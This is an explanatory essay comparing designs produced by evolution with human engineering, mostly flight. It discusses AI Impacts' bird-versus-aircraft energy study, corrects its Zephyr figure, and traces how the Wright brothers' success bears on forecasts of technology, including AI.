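# Human engineering and biological evolution compared, as evidence of what technology can achieve

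## What is compared, and what could the comparison show?

Birds and aeroplanes fly, leaves and solar panels capture sunlight, and brains and computers process information. In each pair, natural selection produced the first design and human engineers produced the second. Biologists and engineers have long compared such pairs, either to find ideas worth borrowing or to learn which features any such design must have because of physics. People who try to foresee technology also use the comparison, because engineers may learn what to expect from living things that already do something no machine does. Much of the interest is in a human-built mind, meaning a machine with the general intellectual abilities of a human, whether or not it would be conscious.

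### Two ways of arriving at a design

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains the process using three principles that the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970: individuals in a population differ in body and behaviour, these differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents pass the advantage on to their offspring. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, so fewer of them starve and more live to pass their long legs on to their young. Over a great many generations, the same process can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

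The arithmetic of a single round is short. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A and a, which make up shares p and q of all the copies in a population. Let x be the average reproductive success of organisms with two copies of A, y that of organisms with one copy of each version, and z that of organisms with two copies of a. In the simplest model, the share of A in the next generation is

p′ = (xp² + ypq) / (xp² + 2ypq + zq²)

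With x at 1.10, y at 1.05 and z at 1.00, a version that starts at 1 percent rises to about 1.05 percent after one generation and becomes the majority in a little under a hundred generations. The formula does not include speed, strength or energy use. These matter only so far as they change the number of offspring, so there is no general reason to expect an animal to be the best possible solution to any one engineering problem.

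Engineers start from a purpose. They can discard most bad designs on paper or in a model, and they learn from tests why a design failed. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes how research engineers use experiment and theory together to find out how far they can rely on a theory in design. *Transition Processes in Technological Systems* (2025) contrasts random genetic change and natural selection with deliberate change by engineers and selection by markets.

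Human engineering and biological evolution differ in degree. Wagner and Rosen (2014), in *Spaces of the possible*, list nine features that biological and technological innovation share, including trial and error and the repeated, independent origin of similar inventions. Engineers have also copied the biological procedure in Evolution Strategies, a family of computer methods that generate many candidate solutions, keep the better ones and vary them again.

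People often describe both engineering and evolution as searches. Kell and Lurie-Luke (2015), in *The virtue of innovation*, picture innovation as movement over a landscape whose height represents success, with small improvements nearby and disruptive ones further away. Erwin (2017), in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, objects that the picture assumes a fixed space of possibilities, whereas evolution also creates new spaces. This objection matters little when comparing a finished bird with a finished aeroplane, but it matters more for claims about how long evolution took to solve a problem, because it may be unclear when the problem arose.

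### A shared problem, a measure and a boundary

A comparison needs two designs that address the same problem and a measure of their performance, such as distance travelled per unit of energy. It also needs a rule for which energy, materials and manufacturing steps to count for each design.

A horse carrying a rider uses about half as much energy per kilometre as the average new American vehicle. According to the EPA (2026), the American environmental regulator, that vehicle travels 27.2 miles on a gallon of fuel in model year 2024. At 33.7 kilowatt-hours per gallon, it uses about 2.8 megajoules per kilometre. In *Physiological responses of young thoroughbred horses to intermittent high-intensity treadmill training*, Ohmura, Matsui and colleagues (2013) estimate that a 450-kilogram horse carrying 60 kilograms of rider and tack used roughly 10.1 megajoules in an 8,000-metre track workout, or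 about 1.3 megajoules per kilometre.

Other measures reverse the result. With four people in the car, the energy per passenger falls to around 0.7 megajoules per kilometre, and the car does better. The car also does better on total mass moved per unit of energy, including the vehicle or animal itself, if it weighs more than about 1.1 tonnes, as nearly every new American car does. The car is also much faster. The horses in the study reached about 13.5 metres per second, or 49 kilometres per hour, over distances of up to a kilometre, and a car can hold twice that speed for hours.

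Which energy uses are counted matters just as much. The figure for the horse covers only the workout, but a horse also eats overnight and on days when nobody rides it, while a parked car uses almost no fuel. Counting a year's feed against a year's riding could eliminate the horse's advantage. Including the energy used by the refinery, the steelworks and the assembly plant in the car's total shifts the comparison back in the horse's favor, because a mare produces another horse largely from grass.

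Sweeping verdicts tend to leave all of this out. *How Was Nature Able to Discover Its Own Laws—Twice?* (2021) calls nature "the ultimate technologist", ahead of humans in fields from polymer science to electrical engineering. It gives no measure for this comparison, so the claim can't be checked.

The fullest book-length comparison of mechanical designs, *Cats' Paws and Catapults* (1998) by the Duke University biologist Steven Vogel, is also more careful. Vogel asks why the things people build look so different from those other organisms build, when both use the same earthly materials, in the same air and water and under the same gravity. Human technology is full of right angles, wheels and stiff parts, while living things are mostly rounded and flexible. A 1998 review in American Scientist describes his thesis as the claim that living things are a proper benchmark for human technology, which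 has nothing else to be compared with. Features that the two share point to constraints on any designer, while differences may come from history or circumstances. The book covers mechanics but not chemistry or computation, so it doesn't directly compare brains with computers.

The same reviewer doubts Vogel's view that animals would be better off with structural metals, because animals and people may not face the same problem. Metals serve people well partly because a smith can hammer a bent piece straight, and no animal can do that to a tooth. Continual growth or replacement probably suits the animal better.

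Accurate figures about spider silk can support a false conclusion. Vogel's essay *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* (2003) disputes a reviewer's claim that living things are utterly superior as technologists. The reviewer had cited silk as five times as strong as steel for its weight and five times as impact-resistant as Kevlar. Both comparisons more or less hold. Vogel's table gives silk and steel the same tensile strength, 2.0 gigapascals, but steel is about six times as dense. Silk absorbs about 160,000 joules per kilogram before it breaks, against 30,000 for Kevlar. But steel is twenty times as stiff as silk, and Kevlar is nearly twice as strong as silk. Silk also returns only 35 percent of the energy that goes into stretching it. This helps a web hold flies, which would otherwise bounce out, but it would make silk a poor spring.

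### Four conclusions that need different evidence

People draw at least four conclusions from such comparisons. One is that a thing is possible. The others concern how good a human version can become, how soon it will match nature, and whether engineers must copy nature's method. People can switch from one conclusion to another in an argument without anyone noticing.

Possibility is the easiest to establish. An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to a case that already exists, and one spider is enough to show that a fibre can absorb 160,000 joules per kilogram. But the proof covers only what the case contains. Zimmer (1998), reviewing Vogel's book for *Discover*, reports Vogel's warning about using silk for parachute cords. Silk heats up as it stretches, and although a thin strand sheds the heat at once, a thick cord might snap. The spider also doesn't show that people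 can make the fibre. Vogel remarked in 2003 that chemists were poor at making proteins of an exact sequence by the gram, let alone by the ton. An argument that people can build something because it exists therefore needs a further premise about human abilities.

Nature's best performance is neither an upper limit on how good a human version can become nor a level that engineers are guaranteed to reach. Vogel points out that heat engines, which no animal contains, can far exceed muscle in efficiency and in power for their weight. But people cannot build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, observes in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. Estimating the attainable level requires physical theory about the maximum, or measurements of many human designs, preferably ones whose makers were trying to improve the quantity being estimated.

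A comparison made at one moment doesn't show how fast technology is improving. To predict when engineers will match an animal, a forecaster needs a series of dated human designs, all measured against the same natural benchmark, and some reason to think the trend will continue. If no human design exists yet, the forecaster has to rely on the pattern of progress in other technologies and assume that the new case resembles them.

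To compare methods, we have to look at how the designs work. Vogel's article *Better Bent Than Broken* offers a good test case in arteries, which stretch to smooth the pulsing flow from the heart. An ordinary elastic tube would fail at this, because any spot that begins to bulge keeps bulging, as in a long balloon. Arteries avoid this problem by getting stiffer as they stretch. Vertebrates use one protein for this, squid and octopuses another, and crabs and lobsters a third. Such convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve a similar trait independently, suggests that elastic tubes must stiffen as they stretch in order to smooth a pulse, though evidently no particular protein is needed. Elastic tubes aren't necessary either, since engineers usually smooth the flow by running several cylinders slightly out of step. Convergence among animals can therefore reveal what one approach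 requires without ruling out others, and a single human success with a different method is enough to refute the claim that nature's method is necessary.

Vogel wrote in his book that nature is "a poor guide to what's worth doing", and he found the record of copying it closely unimpressive. He still thought silk worth studying because it might show how a polymer's structure produces its properties. A manufacturer could then look for a different material that performs similarly and suits factory production.

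### The AI Impacts project

A more systematic attempt began in December 2019, when AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, announced *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*. The group proposed to collect the best natural and human solutions to many problems, with figures for their performance and, on the human side, figures over time. It listed 32 candidates. Many concern movement and force (flying, swimming, jumping, striking, picking up heavy things). Others concern light, sound and chemical detection, and the rest range from adhesiveness and toxicity to liver function and the storage of energy. For each problem the group meant to ask five questions:

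1. How long do engineers take to reach half of evolution's best performance, to match it, and to double or triple it?
2. What shape does the curve of human performance have around the point where it first matches evolution's?
3. How efficient, for the energy or mass they use, are the first human designs that match evolution's performance?
4. After engineers match evolution in absolute performance, how much longer do they take to find a more efficient design?
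5. How closely do the first equally good human designs resemble evolution's best ones?

Three of these questions, on the delays and the shape of the curve, bear on how soon a human version will match nature. The question about resemblance bears on method, and the one about the efficiency of early designs bears on how good a human version is when it first matches nature. None is about whether the feat is possible, since the natural example already shows that it is. AI Impacts planned to look for patterns in the answers and apply them to artificial and natural intelligence, with more confidence if the answers were similar across problems.

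The choice of problems could bias such a pattern. The list omits self-repair and self-reproduction, where living things are furthest ahead, so an average over it might make engineers seem to catch up faster than they generally do. Deciding which resources and constraints to count is also a problem. In a comment on the group's forum post *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), Gavin Taylor pointed out that organisms run on organic chemistry at room temperature, that many assemble and copy themselves, and that they usually have only the energy and materials they can collect. A table of performance figures doesn't adjust for the human design's freedom from those conditions.

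The project has gone little further. Its page still carries a notice that it has no results, and AI Impacts' wiki lists thirteen pages under the comparison of evolution and engineering, all about flight. Twelve cover individual animals and aircraft. The other, AI Impacts (2020), compares their energy efficiency and finds that the winner depends on whether the measure includes the weight carried. It does not chart progress over time, so it leaves the questions about delay unanswered. The group calls its result weak evidence even about the best flight performance that engineers or evolution could achieve, because the sample is small and none of the animals or machines was optimised purely for the quantities measured.

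## Do aeroplanes fly better than birds?

Aeroplanes fly faster and higher than any bird and carry far heavier loads. Birds are better at changing how they fly and at landing, and no machine of an insect's size can do everything an insect does. AI Impacts chose energy as the measure for its flight study. Whether aeroplanes or birds do better on that measure depends on what counts as energy used, and one of the group's figures is badly wrong.

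### Speed, load, height and range

A Boeing 747 cruises at about 250 metres per second. The wandering albatross, which has the longest wings of any living bird, averages 12 metres per second over the ground and has reached about 24, according to studies collected in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020), written for AI Impacts. The difference in load is much greater. *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (Fernandez, 2020) lists the aircraft's weight as 183.5 tonnes empty and up to 396.9 tonnes at take-off, so it can lift more than its own empty weight in fuel, passengers and freight.

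The solar-powered drone Zephyr flies above 60,000 feet (18 kilometres), much higher than any recorded bird. AALTO (2025), the Airbus subsidiary that builds it, announced a 67-day flight, a record for aircraft. But common swifts stay in the air for as long as ten months, feeding on insects as they fly.

Aeroplanes and birds are closer in range than in speed or load. A 747-300 can fly 12,400 kilometres on full tanks, according to the University of British Columbia's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, and the longest non-stop flights of migrating birds are about as long. Aeroplanes hold the record for distance without refuelling, because the experimental Voyager flew non-stop around the world in 1986.

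### Manoeuvring and landing

An airliner is stable: it tends to return to steady flight after a gust. Designers of fighter jets give up this stability so that the jets can turn more quickly. But Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reports that Harvey and colleagues found that almost all the bird species they studied can fly both stably and unstably, and switch between the two by moving their wings. A gull changes how it responds to a disturbance by adjusting its wrist and elbow.

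Landing is harder for Zephyr than staying up, and both of its record flights ended with the loss of the aircraft. In 2022 it hit storm turbulence on its way down after 64 days, and in 2025 its successor had to ditch in the Indian Ocean, according to Aerospace America. Another prototype returned to Kenya after 13 days. With a 25-metre wingspan and a mass of only 70 kilograms, Zephyr is suited to the thin air of the stratosphere but flies badly in the weather below.

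The albatross has a milder version of the same problem. Its long wings make taking off from the sea its most demanding activity, using four times as much energy as gliding, according to the British Ecological Society's *Wind beneath their wings*. But it has to come down to feed and nest, and it does so year after year.

### Two ways of scoring energy

AI Impacts compared two animals and ten machines on two measures. The first is mass times distance flown per unit of energy, in kilogram-metres per joule. The second is distance flown per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule. The ranges below, which AI Impacts published for nine of the twelve flyers, run from its most pessimistic estimate to its most optimistic.

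| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.25–0.50 | 0.073–0.092 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.0078 |
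| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, as published | 111.7 | 1,490 |

For the albatross, Fernandez divided the average ground speed by a power of about 50 watts and multiplied the result by body masses from 5.9 to 12.7 kilograms. For the 747, he used 10.77 kilograms of fuel per kilometre at 44 megajoules per kilogram. Its score ranges from the value at empty weight to the value at maximum take-off weight.

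A monarch butterfly can fly more than 100 million times as far as a 747 on the same amount of energy. *Flights of wonder*, the post that announced the finished study, says that a monarch can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry, plus whatever it gets from the wind. The monarch's advantage comes entirely from its low mass. The 747 weighs roughly 500 million times as much, and it moves each kilogram about three times as far on the same energy. Any small flyer would do well when judged on distance alone, even if its design were mediocre.

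### What physics allows

A short derivation shows what the first measure depends on. In steady, level flight the lift equals the weight, mg, where m is the mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The thrust has to equal the drag. The drag equals the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, which is the lift a wing or aircraft produces divided by the drag it must overcome. Flying a distance d therefore takes work of mgd / (L/D). If the engine turns a fraction η of its fuel's energy into this work, the energy it uses is

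E = mgd / (η × L/D)

and rearranging gives

m × d / E = η × (L/D) / g

Neither mass nor speed appears on the right-hand side. Speed still matters indirectly, because one part of the drag grows with speed while another, the drag from producing lift, shrinks. Life Itself, in an explanation of the energy aeroplanes use, plots the two parts for a 747 and finds that their sum is smallest at one particular speed. A heavy, fast aircraft is at no disadvantage on this measure if its designers have matched it to the speed that minimises its drag.

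The formula can be checked against the 747. UBC's *Air Transport* uses an engine efficiency of about one third, a drag coefficient of 0.0155 and an effective aspect ratio (the length of the wing relative to its breadth) of 7.4. These values imply a lift-to-drag ratio of about 19, and the formula then gives about 0.65 kg·m/J. AI Impacts' average for the 747-400 is 0.61. The 747-300 has a maximum mass of 378 tonnes, including about 160 tonnes of fuel, so it weighs about 298 tonnes halfway through a long flight. Moving that mass 12,400 kilometres on 160 tonnes of fuel gives a similar 0.52 kg·m/J.

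The formula also sets a rough ceiling. Efficiency can't exceed 1, and the best gliders have a lift-to-drag ratio of about 70, so a flyer that relies on stored energy in still air can't score much above 7 with any wing yet built. This helps explain why all the entries in the first version of the study, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), fell within two orders of magnitude on the first measure. The group took this as some evidence of a natural band of performance that a more determined effort would not easily exceed.

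### The Zephyr figure

In October 2022 AI Impacts added Zephyr to the table with a score of 111.7, and the remark about a natural band disappeared from the page. But something is wrong with this score, because under the formula it would require efficiency times lift-to-drag ratio to equal about 1,100. Even with a perfect motor and propeller, Zephyr would have to glide more than a kilometre for every metre of height it lost.

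*Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (AI Impacts, 2022) divides the aircraft's whole 56,000-kilometre flight by the energy in a single battery charge, about 37.6 megajoules (24 kilograms of batteries at 435 watt-hours per kilogram). But solar panels recharge the batteries by day, so a single charge is not the total energy used. AI Impacts had decided to leave out energy that a flyer collects on the way, and it applied the same rule to the albatross and the butterfly. With this method, though, the same aircraft would have scored twice as high on a flight twice as long.

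It makes more sense to count one battery load for each day of Zephyr's flight. AI Impacts gave the length of the flight as 26 days, which brings the score down to 4.3, but that length is also wrong. AI Impacts took the distance from *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (U.S. Army, 2022), which reports a 64-day flight that more than doubled the previous record of just under 26 days. *Unexpected end to Zephyr 8's record-smashing 64-day endurance flight* (New Atlas) also gives 64 days for the 56,000 kilometres. With 64 battery loads, the score is about 1.7.

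Even this score is probably too high. The calculation assumes that Zephyr empties its batteries every night, and it leaves out the power that goes straight from the panels to the motors by day. If flying by day takes as much energy as flying by night, the score falls to about 0.9, just above the 747's range of scores. The comparison still favours Zephyr, because its energy use is measured from the electricity, after the panels have lost most of the energy in the sunlight. The 747's includes all the energy in its fuel, about two thirds of which its engines turn into waste heat.

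The Zephyr entry alone reversed the study's conclusion. In 2020 the albatross led the best machine, the 747, by a factor of roughly 2 to 8, and *Flights of wonder* summed up the result as "Evolution mostly won." In 2022 AI Impacts concluded that engineers beat evolution on mass times distance by two orders of magnitude. With Zephyr at 1.7 or less, the best machine is at most level with the albatross.

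The same correction cuts Zephyr's result on the second measure from 1,490 metres per kilojoule to about 23, so the best machine is once again the Spirit of Butts' Farm, the model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. The butterfly's lead rises from about 200 times back to between 3,000 and 20,000 times.

### The albatross and the wind

The albatross's score has a similar gap, because the bird takes much of its energy from the wind. Wind blows more slowly just above the waves than it does a few metres higher. In dynamic soaring, an albatross climbs into the wind, turns, and swoops back down with it, gaining airspeed each time it crosses between the slow air and the fast. *Engineers identify key to albatross' marathon flight* (Chu, 2017) reports that a wandering albatross can cover nearly 500 miles in a day this way with only an occasional flap, and that shallow turns along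 an almost straight path worked best in a model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Albatrosses can also ride the air that rises off waves. *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance* (Maywar, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) examines this alongside dynamic soaring.

We can use the formula to estimate how much the wind contributes. Muscle turns roughly a quarter of the energy it uses into work, so without wind a score of 1.4 to 3.0 would require a lift-to-drag ratio of between 55 and 120. Real bird wings fall far short of this. When researchers have tested them as fixed surfaces, their ratios have been lower than those of aeroplane wings. *The influence of flight style on the aerodynamic properties of avian wings* attributes this to rough surfaces, flexibility, differences in shape and the way air behaves around small, slow wings. Even with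 the 747's ratio of 19, an albatross would score about 0.5 using its muscles alone.

In still air, then, the albatross would probably do slightly worse than the 747. Its advantage in the table comes from its skill at using the wind. It's reasonable to count that as part of flying well, but if we do, we should also count Zephyr's use of the sun.

### Flight at insect size

AI Impacts wanted to include very small drones but found no data on them. Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues (2026) have since described one, a 1.29-gram robot, in *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot via Integrated Onboard Sensing*. It flies on four flapping-wing units, whose soft artificial muscles beat 330 times a second. In one test, a person used a joystick to steer it around plants along a 1.2-metre path for 30 seconds, and it landed on a sunflower.

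Robots this small usually depend on cameras around the room to track their position and on an outside computer to keep them upright. This one carries its own sensors and a 7-milligram processor, although a desktop computer did the calculations in many of the test flights. Before this robot, the smallest flying robot that did all its own sensing and computing was an 18-gram quadcopter. A fruit fly controls its flight with about 140,000 neurons.

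The robot still needs an external power source. Its artificial muscles use 2.04 watts while hovering. At 0.68 metres per second, its top speed in tests, that comes to about 0.0004 kg·m/J, 1/150 of the lowest estimate for the monarch. The comparison is a little unfair, since monarchs soar on the wind and this robot is built to hover.

A battery wouldn't help much. Hsiao and colleagues put the lift needed for accurate flight at 1.3 times the robot's weight, which leaves room for roughly half a gram of extra load. A half-gram battery as good as Zephyr's would last less than seven minutes, even ignoring the electronics that raise its voltage and the extra power needed to lift it. Other teams have flown robots of this size without a wire, but only briefly and powered by a laser or very bright lights. MIT researchers have turned to hopping, which uses far less energy than flying, for robots meant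 to search collapsed buildings (MIT, *Hopping gives this tiny robot a leg up*, 2025).

Wear has been another limit. In *Acrobatics at the insect-scale*, Kim, Hsiao and colleagues presented a more durable robot that puts less stress on its flexures, the thin hinges that let the wings move. It could hover for about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, more than 100 times longer than earlier robots of its kind, but a worker bee forages for weeks. In its announcement, *This fast and agile robotic insect could someday aid in mechanical pollination*, MIT still rated the best bug-sized robots as no match for bees in endurance, speed or manoeuvrability.

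Speed and manoeuvrability have improved a good deal since. In December 2025 the same laboratory showed a robot that flies as fast as a bumblebee and completed ten somersaults in 11 seconds, according to MIT News' *MIT engineers design an aerial microrobot*. Electronics360 reports gains of 447 percent in speed and 255 percent in acceleration. The improvement came from a new controller. The team wrote a program that plans the best series of movements, then trained a much faster program to imitate it. Kevin Chen, who heads the laboratory, told MIT AeroAstro that the robot was now comparable to insects in speed, acceleration and how far it tilts, but he did not claim the same for endurance or power.

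Robots that carry their own batteries are much heavier. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) presents AirPulse, a robot with wings shaped like a lime swallowtail's and a wingspan of about 60 centimetres. It is the lightest butterfly-like robot reported to sustain flight without a tether, and it weighs roughly 40 times as much as a monarch. Its builders couldn't shrink a larger model in proportion, because motors, circuit boards and batteries don't come in every size.

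### How close are birds to the best possible wing?

If an albatross's wings are far from the best possible, they are a poor guide to what engineers can achieve. In *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how close bird wings come to the best possible shape, using the outlines of 1,139 wings from 36 of the 41 living orders. They worked out how the outlines vary, then generated a grid of 506 possible wing shapes that extended 20 percent beyond the natural range. After removing 75 shapes whose edges crossed, they scored the rest on four measures used as proxies for energy-efficient flight, tight turning, agility and low drag. They placed the real birds on the resulting map only after this scoring, so the method doesn't assume that any living bird has the best shape.

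Most birds' wings were far from the best shapes, and songbirds and their relatives did poorly on every measure. Albatrosses and other ocean soarers were on average only 65 percent similar to the best shape for aspect ratio, the proxy for energy-efficient flight. Birds that depend on agile flight did much better. Those that catch insects in the air came within 10 percent of the best shape for their combination of measures, and hummingbirds were also close to theirs. Penguins, which flap their wings underwater, averaged 83 percent on agility. Lead author Benton Walters said that for many birds "good enough is good enough", as quoted in the University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds*.

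An albatross's wings have 65 percent of the best aspect ratio, but its loss in performance is probably smaller than that suggests. In UBC's formula, the lift-to-drag ratio grows with the square root of the aspect ratio, so the albatross would lose about a fifth of its lift-to-drag ratio, other things being equal. Longer, thinner wings also have drawbacks that the map doesn't include. Walters and colleagues point out that an albatross already struggles to take off and land without wind, and that it must land to breed. An extinct seabird, *Pelagornis sandersi*, had an estimated aspect ratio of 13, close to the best value of 13.8. The 747, at 7.4, is much further away, but this isn't generally seen as a sign of bad engineering.

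The study also uses flat outlines of fully spread wings, a position that a flapping bird holds for only a fraction of each beat, and it ignores body size. It probably underrates condors and other birds whose separated wingtip feathers reduce drag. Its "best" shapes are only the best in the grid, so they don't set a limit for engineers, who can use materials and proportions that no bird has.

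## What does the invention of the aeroplane show about catching up with nature?

On 17 December 1903, Orville Wright flew a petrol-driven aeroplane for 12 seconds near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. It had fixed wings and propellers, which no bird has, and its engine gave roughly as much power for its weight as a bird's flight muscles do. People who forecast technology have drawn two lessons from this. The history supports the first, that engineers can match a natural ability without copying how the animal does it. There is much weaker evidence for the second, that engineers succeed soon after their machines match nature in some key quantity.

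### From flapping wings to the Wright Flyer

Most early inventors tried to fly by flapping wings. They strapped wings to their arms or, like Leonardo da Vinci, drew machines with levers worked by the arms and legs. People are too weak for this. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), estimates that human muscle at its best gives about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle.

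A bird's wing holds the bird up and drives it forward in the same stroke. The Englishman Sir George Cayley separated the two jobs in a design he engraved on a silver disc in 1799. The design had a fixed wing for lift, a tail for steering and a pair of paddles for propulsion, but Cayley had no engine light enough to power it.

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal studied storks, measured the lift of flat and curved surfaces, and published the results in 1889. From 1891 he made about 2,000 glides, which he controlled by swinging his body. He still hoped to add power by flapping the wingtips. He died after a crash in August 1896.

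Samuel Langley, who headed the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, concentrated on power. His unmanned steam-driven models flew more than half a mile in 1896. He then built a full-sized machine, the Aerodrome. His assistant Charles Manly tried to fly it from a catapult above the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December 1903, but it fell into the river both times.

The Wright brothers left the engine until late. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), writes that they had correctly identified control as the basic problem of flight, and so learned on gliders, with gravity as their source of power. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift and drag of model wings for themselves. By the end of 1902, after three seasons of work on gliders, they had one that they could steer reliably. They began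 designing an engine shortly before Christmas, and it first ran less than two months later, on 12 February 1903, according to Museums Victoria.

### What the Wrights took from birds

The Wrights took the curved shape of their wings from Lilienthal and others, who had taken it from birds. Wilbur Wright had also noticed that buzzards regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers balanced their aeroplane in a similar way, with wings that the pilot could twist using cables.

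The Wright brothers left out flapping, feathers and, for a while, the tail. In his 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, republished by HackerNoon, Wilbur explained that he and Orville had found tails more trouble than help. They also laid the pilot flat, an idea that did not come from birds, because it cut air resistance enough to save half a horsepower. Dropping the tail turned out to be a mistake, and the 1902 glider had one again, a vertical rudder.

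Much of the Flyer had no counterpart in any animal. Struts and wires braced its two stacked wings like a bridge, and chains carried power from a petrol engine to the propellers. On most aeroplanes, designers soon replaced the twisting wing, a method of balancing borrowed from birds, with hinged flaps. Studying birds had still been useful, because it showed the Wrights that anything that flies has to keep correcting its balance from side to side.

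Engineers also learned to build working aeroplanes without fully understanding how birds fly. Kokotajlo quotes an account of early observers who watched buzzards glide without moving their wings and guessed that the birds were drawing some mysterious "upness" from the air. He also cites a history of flapping aircraft that still describes a comprehensive theory of flapping flight as an unsolved problem.

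### One to ten million years

Two days after Langley's first crash, the New York Times printed an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* (1903). It supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flyer, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. It argued that machines would take longer, because a bird that needs to fly keeps trying, while a machine is only passive matter. It concluded that mathematicians and mechanics working together might produce a real flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial, according to the Experimental Aircraft Association's article *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*.

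The editorial is mocking, and its writer may not have meant the number seriously, but people still use versions of its reasoning. It is a mistake to treat the time evolution took as a measure of how long engineers will need. Natural selection works over many generations, whereas the Wrights could put a model wing in their tunnel, measure its lift and try another shape the same day. Evolution was slow at least partly because of its method, so its slowness is weak evidence of how hard flight is for someone with a different method.

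The numbers were also arbitrary. The writer gave no reason for assuming that flying machines would take a thousand times longer to develop than birds took to evolve. Flying birds took millions of years to evolve from their dinosaur ancestors, so the same reasoning with a realistic starting figure would have predicted that aeroplanes were billions of years away.

The editorial's one good point was the suspicion that Langley's calculations were right but that builders could never match them exactly in wood, iron and canvas, and that a flying machine would tolerate very little error. The Wrights solved much of this problem by letting the pilot correct the machine's balance in flight, so the machine didn't have to be perfect.

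### Newcomb's argument from size

The astronomer Simon Newcomb published a more careful argument the same month in *The Independent*, a New York magazine. He included it in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), in a chapter that, according to his preface, also draws on an article in *McClure's Magazine*. A newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, shows that the *Independent* article already contained his main argument.

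Newcomb denied that birds prove human flight is possible. He pointed out that a bird carries its own brain and nerves, while a flying machine would have to carry a man, who is heavier than any flying bird. His argument was sound, because birds prove only that flight is possible at a bird's weight, not at the weight of a machine carrying a person.

Newcomb's main argument was that flying machines become harder to get off the ground as they get bigger. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each pound has less wing to support it. Beyond a certain size, the machine can't lift itself. He concluded that the smallest possible machine would be the first to succeed, and doubted that one large enough to carry a person could fly.

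The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out speed. Lift grows with the area of the wing and with the square of the airspeed. For a machine of length L flying at speed v, the lift is proportional to L²v² and the weight to L³. The two stay in balance if

v² ∝ L, or v ∝ √L

A machine twice the size therefore has to fly about 41 percent faster and, if its lift-to-drag ratio stays the same, needs about 41 percent more engine power per pound. The law makes large machines harder to power and land and puts more stress on their parts, but it doesn't set a maximum size for flight. Newcomb himself had explained a few pages earlier that a tilted plane will carry any weight if it moves fast enough.

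He thought speed created a fatal problem, because a pilot who slowed down to land would drop "a dead mass". But he was picturing a flat, square wing of 100 square feet moving at a few hundred feet per second. The Flyer weighed 62.5 pounds per horsepower and carried 1.47 pounds on each square foot of wing, according to *1903 Wright Flyer Specifications*. With 12 horsepower, it therefore had about 510 square feet of wing. A curved wing of that size could hold the machine up at less than 50 feet per second, and the Wrights landed at a much lower ground speed by flying into a strong wind.

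Newcomb's argument also applied only to machines built "on the same model". Alexander Graham Bell had objected that an inventor could change the model as the machine grew, for example by combining many small wings. Newcomb accepted this, but still concluded that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. An argument about enlarging one design can't support a conclusion about every possible design. He also considered only steam and electricity as power sources, although petrol engines were already driving cars.

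Newcomb's prediction that the smallest machine would come first has also held up badly. Langley's models did fly before any aeroplane with a pilot, but more than a century later engineers still struggle to build insect-sized robots that can carry their own power. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reports that Newcomb was still doubtful about the future of flying in September 1908, when the Wrights had already begun public demonstrations.

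### Did engines decide the date?

Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argues that a simple forecast would have worked in the same period. He imagines an optimist in the late 1800s who says the key variables are the power and weight of engines. The optimist expects a flying machine within a few years of engines reaching a higher power-to-weight ratio than bird muscle. A modern counterpart makes the same kind of prediction about AI. The key variables are now the size of an artificial neural network and the length of its training, and the milestone is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

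To check the forecast about flight, Kokotajlo had a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect figures for historical engines. The graph shows that the engines' power-to-weight ratio improved over time, and that the first flight came at about the time they matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo had guessed this before he saw the data. He concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane but not the decade it appeared.

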